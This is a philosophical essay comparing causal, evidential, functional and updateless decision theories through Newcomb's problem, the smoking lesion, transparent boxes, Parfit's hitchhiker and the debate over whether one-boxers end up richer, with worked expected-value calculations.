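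To get from the early commitment to the late choice, Yudkowsky and Soares need a non-causal kind of dependence, which they call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Seeing the result on one lets us be confident about the other, though neither affects the other. This holds even if the calculators share no manufacturer or history, as when a civilisation on the far side of the universe built one of them.

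Causal dependence counts as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Mere correlation doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

In Newcomb's problem, the shared function takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns a choice. She computes it when she deliberates, and the predictor computes it, or something close to it, when it works through its model of her. If that model is imperfect, the prediction still depends on the function, but less strongly. When an FDT agent considers two-boxing, she supposes that the function returns "two boxes" wherever anyone computes it, so she also supposes that the predictor probably left the box empty.

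Isaacs and Levinstein show that FDT changes little in CDT. The FDT formula looks the same as their CDT formula, but K now contains only what the *decision procedure* can't influence. The prediction therefore moves from K to C, the things that vary with the choice, and one-boxing beats two-boxing by as much as it does under EDT. The lesion stays in K because no output of the agent's decision procedure would have given her a different artery. An FDT agent thus smokes for the same reason as a CDT agent, and Lewis's complaint about managing the news doesn't apply to her.

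Yudkowsky and Soares also use subjunctive dependence to reject the dominance argument. To say that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more, they argue, one must imagine the agent's body acting differently while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Each decision theory has its own account of what would happen if the agent chose differently, and so its own notion of dominance. If we hold fixed the match between choice and prediction, two-boxing pays less.

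Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that causal decision theorists need not imagine anything so strange. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they can suppose that her decision function returns one-boxing without supposing that the box's contents change. If the box is in fact empty and someone asks what she would get by taking it alone, the ordinary answer is "nothing". Schwarz allows that when the predictor is very reliable, the question can also be read so that a different choice would mean the predictor had foreseen it. But English usage doesn't settle which reading should guide a choice.

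### The deterministic twin

The case for counting something beyond causation is clearest when two systems certainly compute the same thing. One example is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma played by two distant copies of a deterministic program, each of which aims only to maximize its own money. Both copies get the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

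A CDT agent defects here too, by taking the $1,000. If she is 99% sure that her copy will do the same, she values taking the money at $11,000 and sending it at $10,000. But she expects to have a million if she sends the money, because she knows that her copy will then send it too. Her calculation relies on outcomes in which she and her copy choose differently, which can't occur. To get a particular sentence onto the whiteboard in her copy's room, she would only have to write it on her own whiteboard.

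Nobody in this case rewards irrational people, so the two-boxer can't blame an eccentric predictor. She can still argue that the agent should treat the copy's choice as fixed because the agent has no control over it, even though the agent knows the two choices will match. This position is consistent, but it requires the agent to ignore a connection that nothing she does could break. The case is a serious challenge to the claim that only causal effects matter.

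An EDT agent sends the money because her choice is perfect evidence about her copy's, and an FDT agent sends it because the same function produces both choices. One way to separate these explanations is to let the agent practise first, choosing in any way she likes, on a whim or by counting the letters in a sentence. Her twin, given the same inputs, still matches her. The correlation between smoking and the lesion probably wouldn't survive such practice. If half of all people have the lesion and she refrained from smoking in a million practice lives, the correlation would hold only if she lacked the lesion every time. A predictor could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how it makes its predictions.

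If the predictor works by simulation, there is also a causal argument for one-boxing. The agent may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the box to be full or empty. If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing has an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 from the opaque box and an expected loss of ½ × $1,000 from the transparent one, a net gain of $499,500. But this assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If each cares only about herself, and the simulation ends once it has chosen, two-boxing has the higher expected value by $500. The argument also does not apply to the twins, who know that they are both real and care only about their own money.

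### Predictors that don't run the algorithm

A predictor can be accurate without computing anything the agent computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's nationality. It might also use her past choices, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she struggles to leave it behind. None of these methods involves running her algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, in which case FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

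Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

Demski's answer is stronger than it first appears if the agent knows the predictor's method. A Scot who knows that the predictor goes by nationality alone can work out that her box is full, and taking the other box as well won't change her nationality. Even an EDT agent two-boxes here, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. For the same reason, she smokes in the smoking lesion problem once she has noticed her craving.

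If she knows only the predictor's record, she has to allow for several methods. Let s be her probability that the prediction depends subjunctively on her choice. If it does, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. If it doesn't, one-boxing leaves that chance alone. Either way she gives up $1,000. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes when

s × $980,000 > $1,000, that is, when s is above about 0.001.

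So FDT recommends one-boxing against almost any predictor whose method is unknown. MacAskill's objection is still strong for people who would one-box even if they knew the method had nothing to do with their reasoning. Their intuition supports EDT without the tickle defence, and FDT can't accommodate it.

MacAskill next describes a gradual series of cases. In the first, a physical process, like the lesion, both inclines people to one-box and puts money in their boxes, and FDT recommends two-boxing. At the other end, another agent inspects the process, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills her box accordingly. This looks like prediction, so FDT seems to recommend one-boxing, although the process still influences the box's contents, now through the agent. Between these cases are agents who only partly understand what they are doing. The series can also be built without an agent,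 by making the process itself more and more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series a tiny physical change has to switch FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

A sudden switch in a theory's recommendation can be harmless. EDT's recommendation switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and nobody minds, because the two acts are almost equally good at that point. The jump MacAskill describes is worse, since one-boxing can go from $1,000 worse to $979,000 better in one step while the accuracy stays the same throughout the series. FDT could avoid the jump if subjunctive dependence came in degrees. The advantage of one-boxing would then grow gradually, and the recommendation would change where it passed zero. But somebody would have to say what the degrees measure, and it can't just be the strength of the correlation, or FDT would turn into EDT.

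MacAskill uses his last case to question whether there is any fact about which algorithm a system runs. A foreign calculator displays the same results as ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when ours does not. It computes the negative of each of our answers if the sign means the same there as here, but the same answers as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning there. MacAskill concludes that whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their symbols, so whether a predictor that simulates the agent runs her algorithm is also a matter of interpretation.

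An agent can allow for reversed labels if she knows that the predictor writes "two" whenever she would say "one", and that it fills the box when it writes "two". It is harder to keep the labelling from counting too many processes as running her algorithm. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, and MacAskill supposes that part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the FDT algorithm. If so, when the agent supposes that her algorithm gives a different output, she would have to suppose a different economy too.

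### Two methods that always agree

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog turned the worry about methods into a principle called Equivalent Predictions. Under this principle, if two prediction methods always give the same result, the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used.

The example has $1,000 in one box and either $3,000 or nothing in the other. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, though neither causes the other. One predictor tests for the gene. Another simulates the agent with the same 99.9% accuracy and errs in exactly the cases where the gene is misleading. If the prediction comes from the simulation, an FDT agent values one-boxing at 0.999 × $3,000, or $2,997, and two-boxing at $1,003, so she one-boxes. If it comes from the gene test, she takes the contents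 as given and two-boxes. Yet every person would find the same amount in her box under either method. Bentham's Bulldog adds a version in which both predictors send a signal and the first to arrive determines the contents. Since the signals always agree, it can hardly matter which arrives first.

This is a serious objection to FDT, but its reasoning also counts against CDT, which Bentham's Bulldog favours. If the simulation is replaced with an observer who fills the box after the agent chooses, the agent's choice causes the contents, so a CDT agent one-boxes. She would two-box if the contents depended on a gene test that always agreed with the observer, even though each person's boxes would hold the same amounts under either method. A causal decision theorist will say that the two methods give the same results for the choices people actually make, but would give different results if someone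 chose differently. A defender of FDT can say the same about the gene test and the simulation. Only someone willing to decide by correlations alone can accept the reasoning in full.

The defender's answer then relies on a claim about what the simulation would have returned, and both FDT and UDT need an account of what that claim means.

### Two ways to read the dependence

The UDT formula contains the term Pr(E | π), which doesn't specify what else changes when the agent supposes that she has a different policy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that neither available reading of this supposition works for FDT. The argument also applies to UDT, whose formula relies on the same supposition.

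On the simpler reading, the term is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. This requires no theory of algorithms and works for any reliable predictor. But the result is "updateless EDT", which has the same trouble with the lesion as EDT. If learning that her algorithm refrains would make her think that she probably lacks the lesion, refraining is again worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000. Choosing by the prior doesn't help, because in the original case she observes nothing before she chooses.

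One could count only correlations with the outputs of other algorithms as reasons, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a case in which the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's choice then correlates with an algorithm's output, so under this rule she again refrains from smoking.

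The tickle defence solves part of the problem for UDT. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion and that exactly those people feel a craving. A policy can prescribe smoking if the agent feels the craving and not smoking if she doesn't. If the lesion affects only whether she feels the craving, and not which policy she adopts, her policy is no evidence about the lesion. Never smoking then has a prior expected value of $500,000, compared with $500,500 for smoking only with the craving. So an updateless EDT agent smokes if she feels the craving. She chooses wrongly only when the lesion influences her choice of policy in a way she can't observe.

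On the other reading, the dependence is logical. The agent supposes that her decision function returns a different output and works out what else would be different. But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call this kind of supposition *counterpossible*. Schwarz knows of no good model for counterpossible suppositions and gives three reasons for concern.

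Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, in order to refute them, and they accept whatever follows. Doing the same here brings back the problem with proof-based UDT, that a false supposition implies anything. If the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also hold a million dollars. Schwarz's next worry is that the agent's probabilities would no longer obey the usual laws, because she supposes the falsehood while presumably staying certain of the basic arithmetic that rules it out. He also asks whether a function that returned something different in this problem would still return what it does in others. If not, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a *different* act in another problem.

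Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also manage to think about how others' predictions depend on what they do in everyday life.

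The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to. Mathematicians who don't yet know whether a conjecture is true can ask what to expect if it is false, and an agent who hasn't finished deliberating can ask the same about her own output. But she is then conditioning on a fact she is uncertain about, which returns her to the evidential reading. Yudkowsky and Soares's diagrams avoid this only because someone specifies the dependences in advance.

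They also consider having the agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?", which supposes nothing impossible. But the predictor forecast the output of her actual function, so she would still have to imagine it predicting as if that function behaved like the other one.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose only that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Some possible agents are of that kind, so the supposition is contingent and the logical puzzles disappear. The two versions of updateless CDT disagreed about whether changing the kind of agent she is now also changes the evidence the predictor had about her last week. That question remains, and a two-boxer will still answer that the evidence stays the same.

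### Pragmatic FDT

*Pragmatic FDT*, a repair from July 2026, does not try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent starts from the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for parts of the world whose behaviour matches her own decision process after some relabelling of inputs and outputs. For each match, she works out which policy would be best if the matching process also followed it, and weights the result by her probability that the match is real. She performs the CDT act unless she finds something better.

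She looks for matches by ordinary means. An exact copy is easy to recognise. Two programs written differently may still give the same outputs, which she can test by looking for an input on which they differ. If a predictor has an impressive record, she can run randomised trials to see whether it follows people's decisions or only a trait that usually goes with them. The foreign calculator matches ours once she allows for the minus signs. The US economy matters only if someone finds a match she can use, and nobody has found one.

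On this version, the critics are right that FDT as originally stated relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness, and the agent still makes MacAskill's switch. She two-boxes against a predictor that goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge, but one-boxes against a full simulation. She makes a second switch if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is the simulation, one-boxing inside it and two-boxing outside. She also treats the gene test and the simulation differently, contrary to Equivalent Predictions, because she has no evidence that a gene would change with her decision. She can miss a match that exists, and then she falls back on CDT.

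This procedure is much clearer than the original, and it handles the lesion correctly without conditioning on it. But it doesn't answer the two-boxer, because in the evaluation step the agent assumes that choosing her own policy also sets the policy of the matching process. A causal decision theorist can carry out every test, agree that the simulation will match her, and still deny that she therefore controls its output. The best argument against her is still the deterministic twin case, where she has to decide by comparing outcomes that she knows can't happen.

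## Transparent boxes, where the best policy and the best act differ

UDT and EDT agree about the two copies of the program, which observe nothing before they choose. The two theories disagree when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees whether the million is there before she decides. We can call the box that may hold the million the *large box* and the one with the $1,000 the *small box*.

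Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). MacDermott and colleagues trace the transparent boxes further back, to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Drescher's version has an exact rule for filling the large box, which he restated in comments on LessWrong. The predictor first simulates the agent finding $1 million in the large box. It puts the money there for real if the simulated agent leaves the small box behind, and otherwise it leaves the large box empty. A predictor might make the same forecast without a simulation, so the general form of the rule is:

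**Rule A:** the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

### What the agent does when she sees the million

Suppose the large box is full. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent now does the same, because she can see the million and assigns probability 1 to its being in the box whichever act she considers. If she learned that she was about to take both boxes, she would conclude that the predictor had made one of its rare mistakes, rather than doubt that the box was full.

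An EDT agent therefore does much worse by looking, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what she will do blindfolded, she is back in the standard problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. If she looks, she expects only $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. But that principle is most plausible when nobody reacts to what the agent would do with the information, and the predictor does react here, so it isn't obvious that she is wrong to want the blindfold.

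A UDT agent still chooses by her prior. Under rule A, a policy of one-boxing on seeing a full box makes a full box likely, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. An FDT agent does the same. In the comparison by MacDermott and colleagues, the updateful versions of EDT, CDT and FDT all take both boxes here and the updateless versions all take one, a split that doesn't occur when the box is opaque.

MacDermott and colleagues also show that evaluating policies instead of acts is not enough to make an agent one-box. If the agent conditions on the million she sees, every policy that takes both boxes on seeing it is worth $1,001,000, and every policy that takes only one is worth $1,000,000. She one-boxes only if she also stops conditioning on what she sees.

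According to *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, even an updateful follower of timeless decision theory one-boxes after seeing the million. She supposes that her algorithm returns "two boxes" and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including the contents of the box she is looking at. She concludes that the box would have been empty. By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT agent makes the same supposition but keeps the million fixed, so she takes both boxes.

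Transparent boxes separate UDT from standard CDT and EDT, but not from every updateful theory. An updateful theory can also recommend one-boxing if its agent is willing to suppose that what she sees is false.

### Four policies under rule A

The agent must plan for seeing the large box full and for seeing it empty, so she has four policies to choose from. She can one-box in both cases or two-box in both. Dawn Drescher (2022) names the other two in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*. A *conformist* takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty. A *rebel* takes both if it is full and one if it is empty.

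Let the predictor be right 99% of the time about what each agent would do on seeing a full box. The conformist then finds the million 99% of the time, and someone who always two-boxes finds it 1% of the time. Their prior expected values are

W(conformist) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

W(always two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

| Policy | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Prior expected value |
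|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Takes one | Takes both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Rebel | Takes both | Takes one | 1% | $10,010 |

A UDT agent is therefore a conformist under rule A. On average, she earns only $10 more than an agent who always one-boxes, because she can still take the $1,000 when the predictor gets her wrong, which happens 1% of the time.

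The conformist's lead over the agent who always two-boxes is $979,010. To see where it comes from, start with the agent who always two-boxes and change one thing at a time. First raise her chance of a full box from 1% to 99% while she goes on taking both boxes. A full box is worth $1,000,000 more to her than an empty one, so this adds 0.98 × $1,000,000, or $980,000. Then have her leave the small box behind whenever the large one is full. That costs her $1,000 in 99% of cases, or $990. The result is

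$980,000 − $990 = $979,010

The whole gain comes from the full box becoming more probable. When she sees the million, the conformist only loses money. If we make the two changes in the opposite order, the loss is $10 and the gain is $979,020, but the gain still comes entirely from the change in probability.

Here the agent's policy affects how often she sees a full box, whereas the commuter's plans for her umbrella did not affect how often rain was forecast. The best policy can therefore include an act that is worse than the alternative in the state where she performs it. This does not settle whether the $980,000 gives any reason to an agent who is already looking at the million.

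As with the opaque box, there is a gain only if the chance of a full box depends on the policy. If it doesn't, an updateless agent takes both boxes too.

Gary Drescher, who favours one-boxing, pressed Wei Dai on this point. In Dai's world program, the predictor and the agent run the same algorithm S. Drescher wrote a different program in which the predictor examines a fixed algorithm S1 and the agent runs S. In that program, supposing that S returns something else doesn't change S1, so the agent takes both boxes. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one but thought that UDT still had to explain why, because otherwise the choice of program might already assume the answer that UDT was meant to supply.

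### Why the rule mentions what the agent sees

With transparent boxes, the simpler rule that the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts one-boxing fails for some agents. It is good enough for an opaque box, where the agent has only one epistemic state. But when the boxes are transparent, the rebel two-boxes if the large box is full and one-boxes if it is empty, so either forecast would be wrong. The conformist one-boxes if it is full and two-boxes if it is empty, so either forecast would be right and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

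MacDermott and colleagues find the simpler rule in some published versions of the problem. Christopher Meacham dealt with that rule by forbidding agents to adopt policies like the rebel's. Rule A needs no such ban, because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do in a single epistemic state. When a LessWrong commenter raised the rebel as a difficulty, Gary Drescher replied that she gets an empty box and then one-boxes, which breaks none of the rules. The predictor was not forecasting what she would do on seeing the box empty. By the same reasoning, a predictor that leaves a conformist's box empty has made a mistake, even though she then takes both boxes.

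The predictor's record is harder to check when the boxes are transparent. Someone who sees a full box shows by her choice whether the prediction was right, but someone who sees an empty one can only claim that she would have left the $1,000 if the million had been there. Arbital's version of the problem includes people who are indignant about their empty boxes but probably wrong about what they would have done, given how accurate the predictor is in the cases that can be tested.

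Arbital also says that the predictor should be fallible. An agent who sees a full box and knows that the predictor never errs would have to treat two-boxing as impossible while considering it. A 1% chance of error removes that distraction.

### The rule that tests the empty box

The predictor could just as well base its forecast on the agent's other epistemic state:

**Rule B:** the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box empty.

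At 99% accuracy, the rebel now does best. She finds the million 99% of the time and takes both boxes, so her policy is worth an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990. The other 1% of the time, she takes only the empty box, leaves the $1,000 behind, and gets nothing.

A conformist who leaves $1,000 behind under rule A at least gets a million dollars, but a rebel who leaves it behind when facing an empty box under rule B gets nothing, and she knows it. Her policy still beats always two-boxing by $979,990, again because it raises the chance of a full box, and UDT prescribes it.

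Gary Drescher accepts a conclusion of this kind in *Good and Real*, for a variant with two simulations and a random event. He argues that an agent who finds the large box empty should still give up the $1,000, because her willingness to do so would have earned her a larger reward if the random event had turned out differently. Many people who would one-box when they can see the million will find this much harder to accept.

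A stricter predictor could test both states, and fill the box only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box in each. The best policy is then always to one-box:

| Policy | Rule B | Both states tested |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Rebel | $990,990 | $10,010 |

The claim that UDT one-boxes in the transparent problem is therefore incomplete unless the rule is stated. Under rule B, a UDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as CDT and EDT agents do. She disagrees with them about what to do when she sees that the box is empty.

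People often argue about these cases without noticing that they are assuming different rules. In the LessWrong discussion *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, one commenter insists that the agent should one-box even if she sees that the box is empty, and adds that anyone properly disposed to do so will never have to. Another replies that changing one's behaviour in response to new evidence is important. A UDT agent agrees with the first commenter under rule B, but with the second under rule A, where leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains her nothing and lowers her prior expected value by $10. Critics who reject UDT because it supposedly tells people to leave that money behind are therefore right about its advice only under rule B.

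### An agent who might be the simulation

The causal argument for one-boxing against a predictor that works by simulation also applies under rule A. The simulated agent also sees a full box, so the agent can't tell from seeing the million whether she is the real one. Dawn Drescher argues that this uncertainty is enough to make both kinds of agent one-box. Suppose a CDT agent assigns a 1% chance to being the simulation and assumes that the real agent will take both boxes anyway. If she is the simulation, one-boxing earns the real agent another $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000, or $9,010.

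She still ranks acts by updated expected value, but her view of what she learned when she looked has changed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether CDT could defend more policies in this way. An *ex ante* optimal policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to before she faced the problem. As with the opaque box, the argument works only if a simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. It also requires a predictor that runs a simulation the agent could mistake for her own situation, and many predictors don't.

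### Parfit's hitchhiker

A person who is good at reading faces can take the predictor's place. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward, payable at his home, if she takes him there. But he can't lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

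In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the agent is dying, and being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants her to pay $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once safely in the city, a CDT agent sees that paying can no longer help her. An EDT agent already knows she has been rescued, so paying would give her no further evidence of it. Neither would pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. UDT and FDT agents would pay, so they almost always get the ride.

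Being in the city corresponds to seeing a full box under rule A, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the small box behind. If we count rescue as worth $1,000,000 and being left in the desert as worth nothing, the two policies come to

W(pay) = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

W(refuse) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The gap is $979,010, the same as the conformist's lead over the agent who always two-boxes, and it divides the same way. The better chance of reaching the city is worth $980,000, and paying on arrival costs $990 in expectation. The only difference is that the agent in the desert has no small box to take if she is left there, so adding $1,000 to every outcome gives the $990,010 and $11,000 in the table for rule A.

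Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, explains how the driver's forecast depends on the agent's later choice. The agent works out in the desert what she would do in the city and can't stop her face from showing it, so the driver doesn't need to simulate anyone. Yudkowsky adds that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading her. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

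Many people think it is rational to pay the driver and also to take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these intuitions conflict because the problems are equivalent, and that people probably judge them differently because of how the stories are told. Readers vividly imagine the money on the table in the box problem and death in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. By refusing to pay, the hitchhiker would also be betraying someone who had saved her life. They conclude that the intuition for two-boxing deserves little trust.

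The equivalence could equally count against the intuition in favour of paying. Most people think you should keep a promise to a rescuer whatever the right theory of rational choice is, but the agent in front of the boxes has made no promise. Yudkowsky tries to remove the promise's influence by making both the driver and the hitchhiker perfectly selfish, but then it is less obvious that the hitchhiker should pay when she reaches the city.

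Parfit drew a different conclusion from his case. He was discussing the self-interest theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. On this theory, the stranded driver should make himself trustworthy if he can, because trustworthy people get home. But it is also irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself, which would include paying the reward. Parfit saw no contradiction, because it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to some irrational acts. A causal decision theorist can say the same about the conformist who leaves $1,000 beside a visible million.

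## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

A causal decision theorist can call it irrational to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible in the other box, but she has to admit that the people who would leave it are the ones who find the million there. Her opponents have long asked what use her kind of rationality is if it keeps her poor. David Lewis, a two-boxer, gave this question its usual name, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", in 1981.

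Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, examines a version of the argument that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. On average, people who one-box in Newcomb's problem earn more than people who two-box.
2. Everybody can see this in advance.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore tells everyone who faces the problem to choose what foreseeably does worse.

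Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Two-boxers generally accept the first two premises, but they object to inferring what one agent should do from what two groups of people earn.

### The causal theorist's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gibbard and Harper, and to Lewis, the reply that Newcomb's problem unfairly punishes rational behaviour. CDT agents can't help being CDT agents, and the predictor has left most of them an empty box before they choose. The two groups therefore don't face the same boxes. Take 100 people of each kind:

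| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box has the same contents, whether it is full or empty. One-boxers are ahead overall only because nearly all of them have full boxes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital can save a larger share of both its mild and its severe cases than its rival does, and still lose a larger share of its patients overall, because more of its cases are severe. A patient should still choose that hospital, since his choice doesn't change how ill he is.

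A causal decision theorist reasons about the boxes as the patient reasons about the hospitals. A defender of FDT will say that the cases differ, because the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice, while the severity of an illness doesn't depend on which hospital the patient chooses. The hospital comparison therefore lets two-boxers explain why they end up poorer without giving up their theory, but it gives one-boxers no new reason to accept that theory. The argument from winnings doesn't add much support for one-boxing either. An EDT agent already treats the average winnings of one-boxers as the expected value of one-boxing, so the argument applies her theory instead of giving independent support for it.

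Causal decision theorists also say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could do this. They imagine one that rewards only people who always choose the alphabetically first act. Nobody would take those people's winnings as a reason to adopt their rule. But we already know that the alphabetical rule leads to bad choices elsewhere, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is what is in dispute. They add that the alphabet predictor responds to how people decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do.

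The two-boxer can answer that her argument from causal influence doesn't depend on anyone's winnings. She calls one-boxing irrational because of that argument, then uses that irrationality to explain why one-boxers end up richer. Her position is consistent, but it returns the dispute to her premises, and the winnings don't support either side.

### Sorting people by theory

With transparent boxes, EDT agents become as poor as CDT agents, but FDT agents still get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares think that everyone, whatever decision theory they hold, would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They argue that it would be strange if parents had to keep the correct theory from their children. They consider this argument more basic than those from precommitment and the value of information, because people would have no reason to precommit or avoid information if doing so didn't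 leave them better off.

A causal decision theorist can have the same wish for the daughter, just as Parfit could wish to be trustworthy while thinking it irrational to pay. This leaves open whether a theory of rational choice should also tell us which dispositions to want.

The argument has also changed in another way. Ahmed and Price sort people by what they *do*, and Yudkowsky and Soares sort them by which theory they *follow*. In Newcomb's problem both ways of sorting give the same result, but in the Smoking Lesion they don't. Bentham's Bulldog claims that EDT agents come out ahead there, because they are less likely to smoke and non-smokers are healthier. This is true of people who refrain, but it needn't be true of people who follow EDT. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, whatever theory they follow. EDT agents refrain and average

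0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

CDT and FDT agents have the lesion as often as EDT agents do, but they also get the $1,000 from smoking, so they average $501,000. Grouping agents by theory therefore puts FDT ahead of CDT in Newcomb's problem and ahead of EDT in the Smoking Lesion.

### A game in which EDT agents earn less

EDT can also earn less than a causal theory in a game without any lesion. In Weatherson's example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent but not to the predictor. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor then tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the game, it has forecast with near-perfect accuracy what she would announce on heads and what she would announce on tails. Her announcement can influence its guess but not its forecast. She receives:

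| Coin | Announcement | If the predictor guesses heads | If it guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, any sensible agent announces "Up", because "Up" brings at least 40 and "Down" brings nothing, and the predictor knows this. On tails, the agent's payoff depends on what the predictor expected.

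Suppose it expected "Up" on tails as well. If it hears "Up", it learns nothing about the coin, and if it hears "Down", its expectation was wrong and it doesn't know what to conclude. Either way it guesses at random, so she gets an average of 34 for "Up" and 22 for "Down". Now suppose it expected "Down" on tails. It then takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so she gets 40 for "Up" and 44 for "Down".

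| On tails | Predictor expected "Up" | Predictor expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Announces "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Announces "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent assumes that the forecast almost certainly matches her choice. She compares 34 with 44 and announces "Down". Her announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

Neither announcement dominates the other, and causal decision theorists disagree about such cases. If p is the agent's probability that the predictor expected "Up", the CDT formula given earlier recommends "Up" whenever p is above 25%. Some causal theories side with EDT, and others permit either announcement. Weatherson uses a theory by Dmitri Gallow, which in this case amounts to adding up each row and choosing the larger total. That is 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down". A follower of Gallow's theory therefore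 announces "Up" however the coin lands, the predictor has to guess at random, and she averages

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

This is about three times what the EDT agent gets. If higher average winnings showed that a theory was right, this game would refute EDT just as Newcomb's problem was supposed to refute CDT.

Weatherson doesn't think it refutes EDT. If we replace the 400 with 50, the follower of Gallow's theory averages only 39.5, while the EDT agent still gets 42. But the 400 is a payoff on heads, where both agents announce "Up". They choose differently only on tails, where nothing has changed. Which agent ends up richer therefore depends on a number that neither considers when making the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't consistently appeal to winnings, and suspects that the same is true of every theory that evaluates a choice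 only by what can still follow from it.

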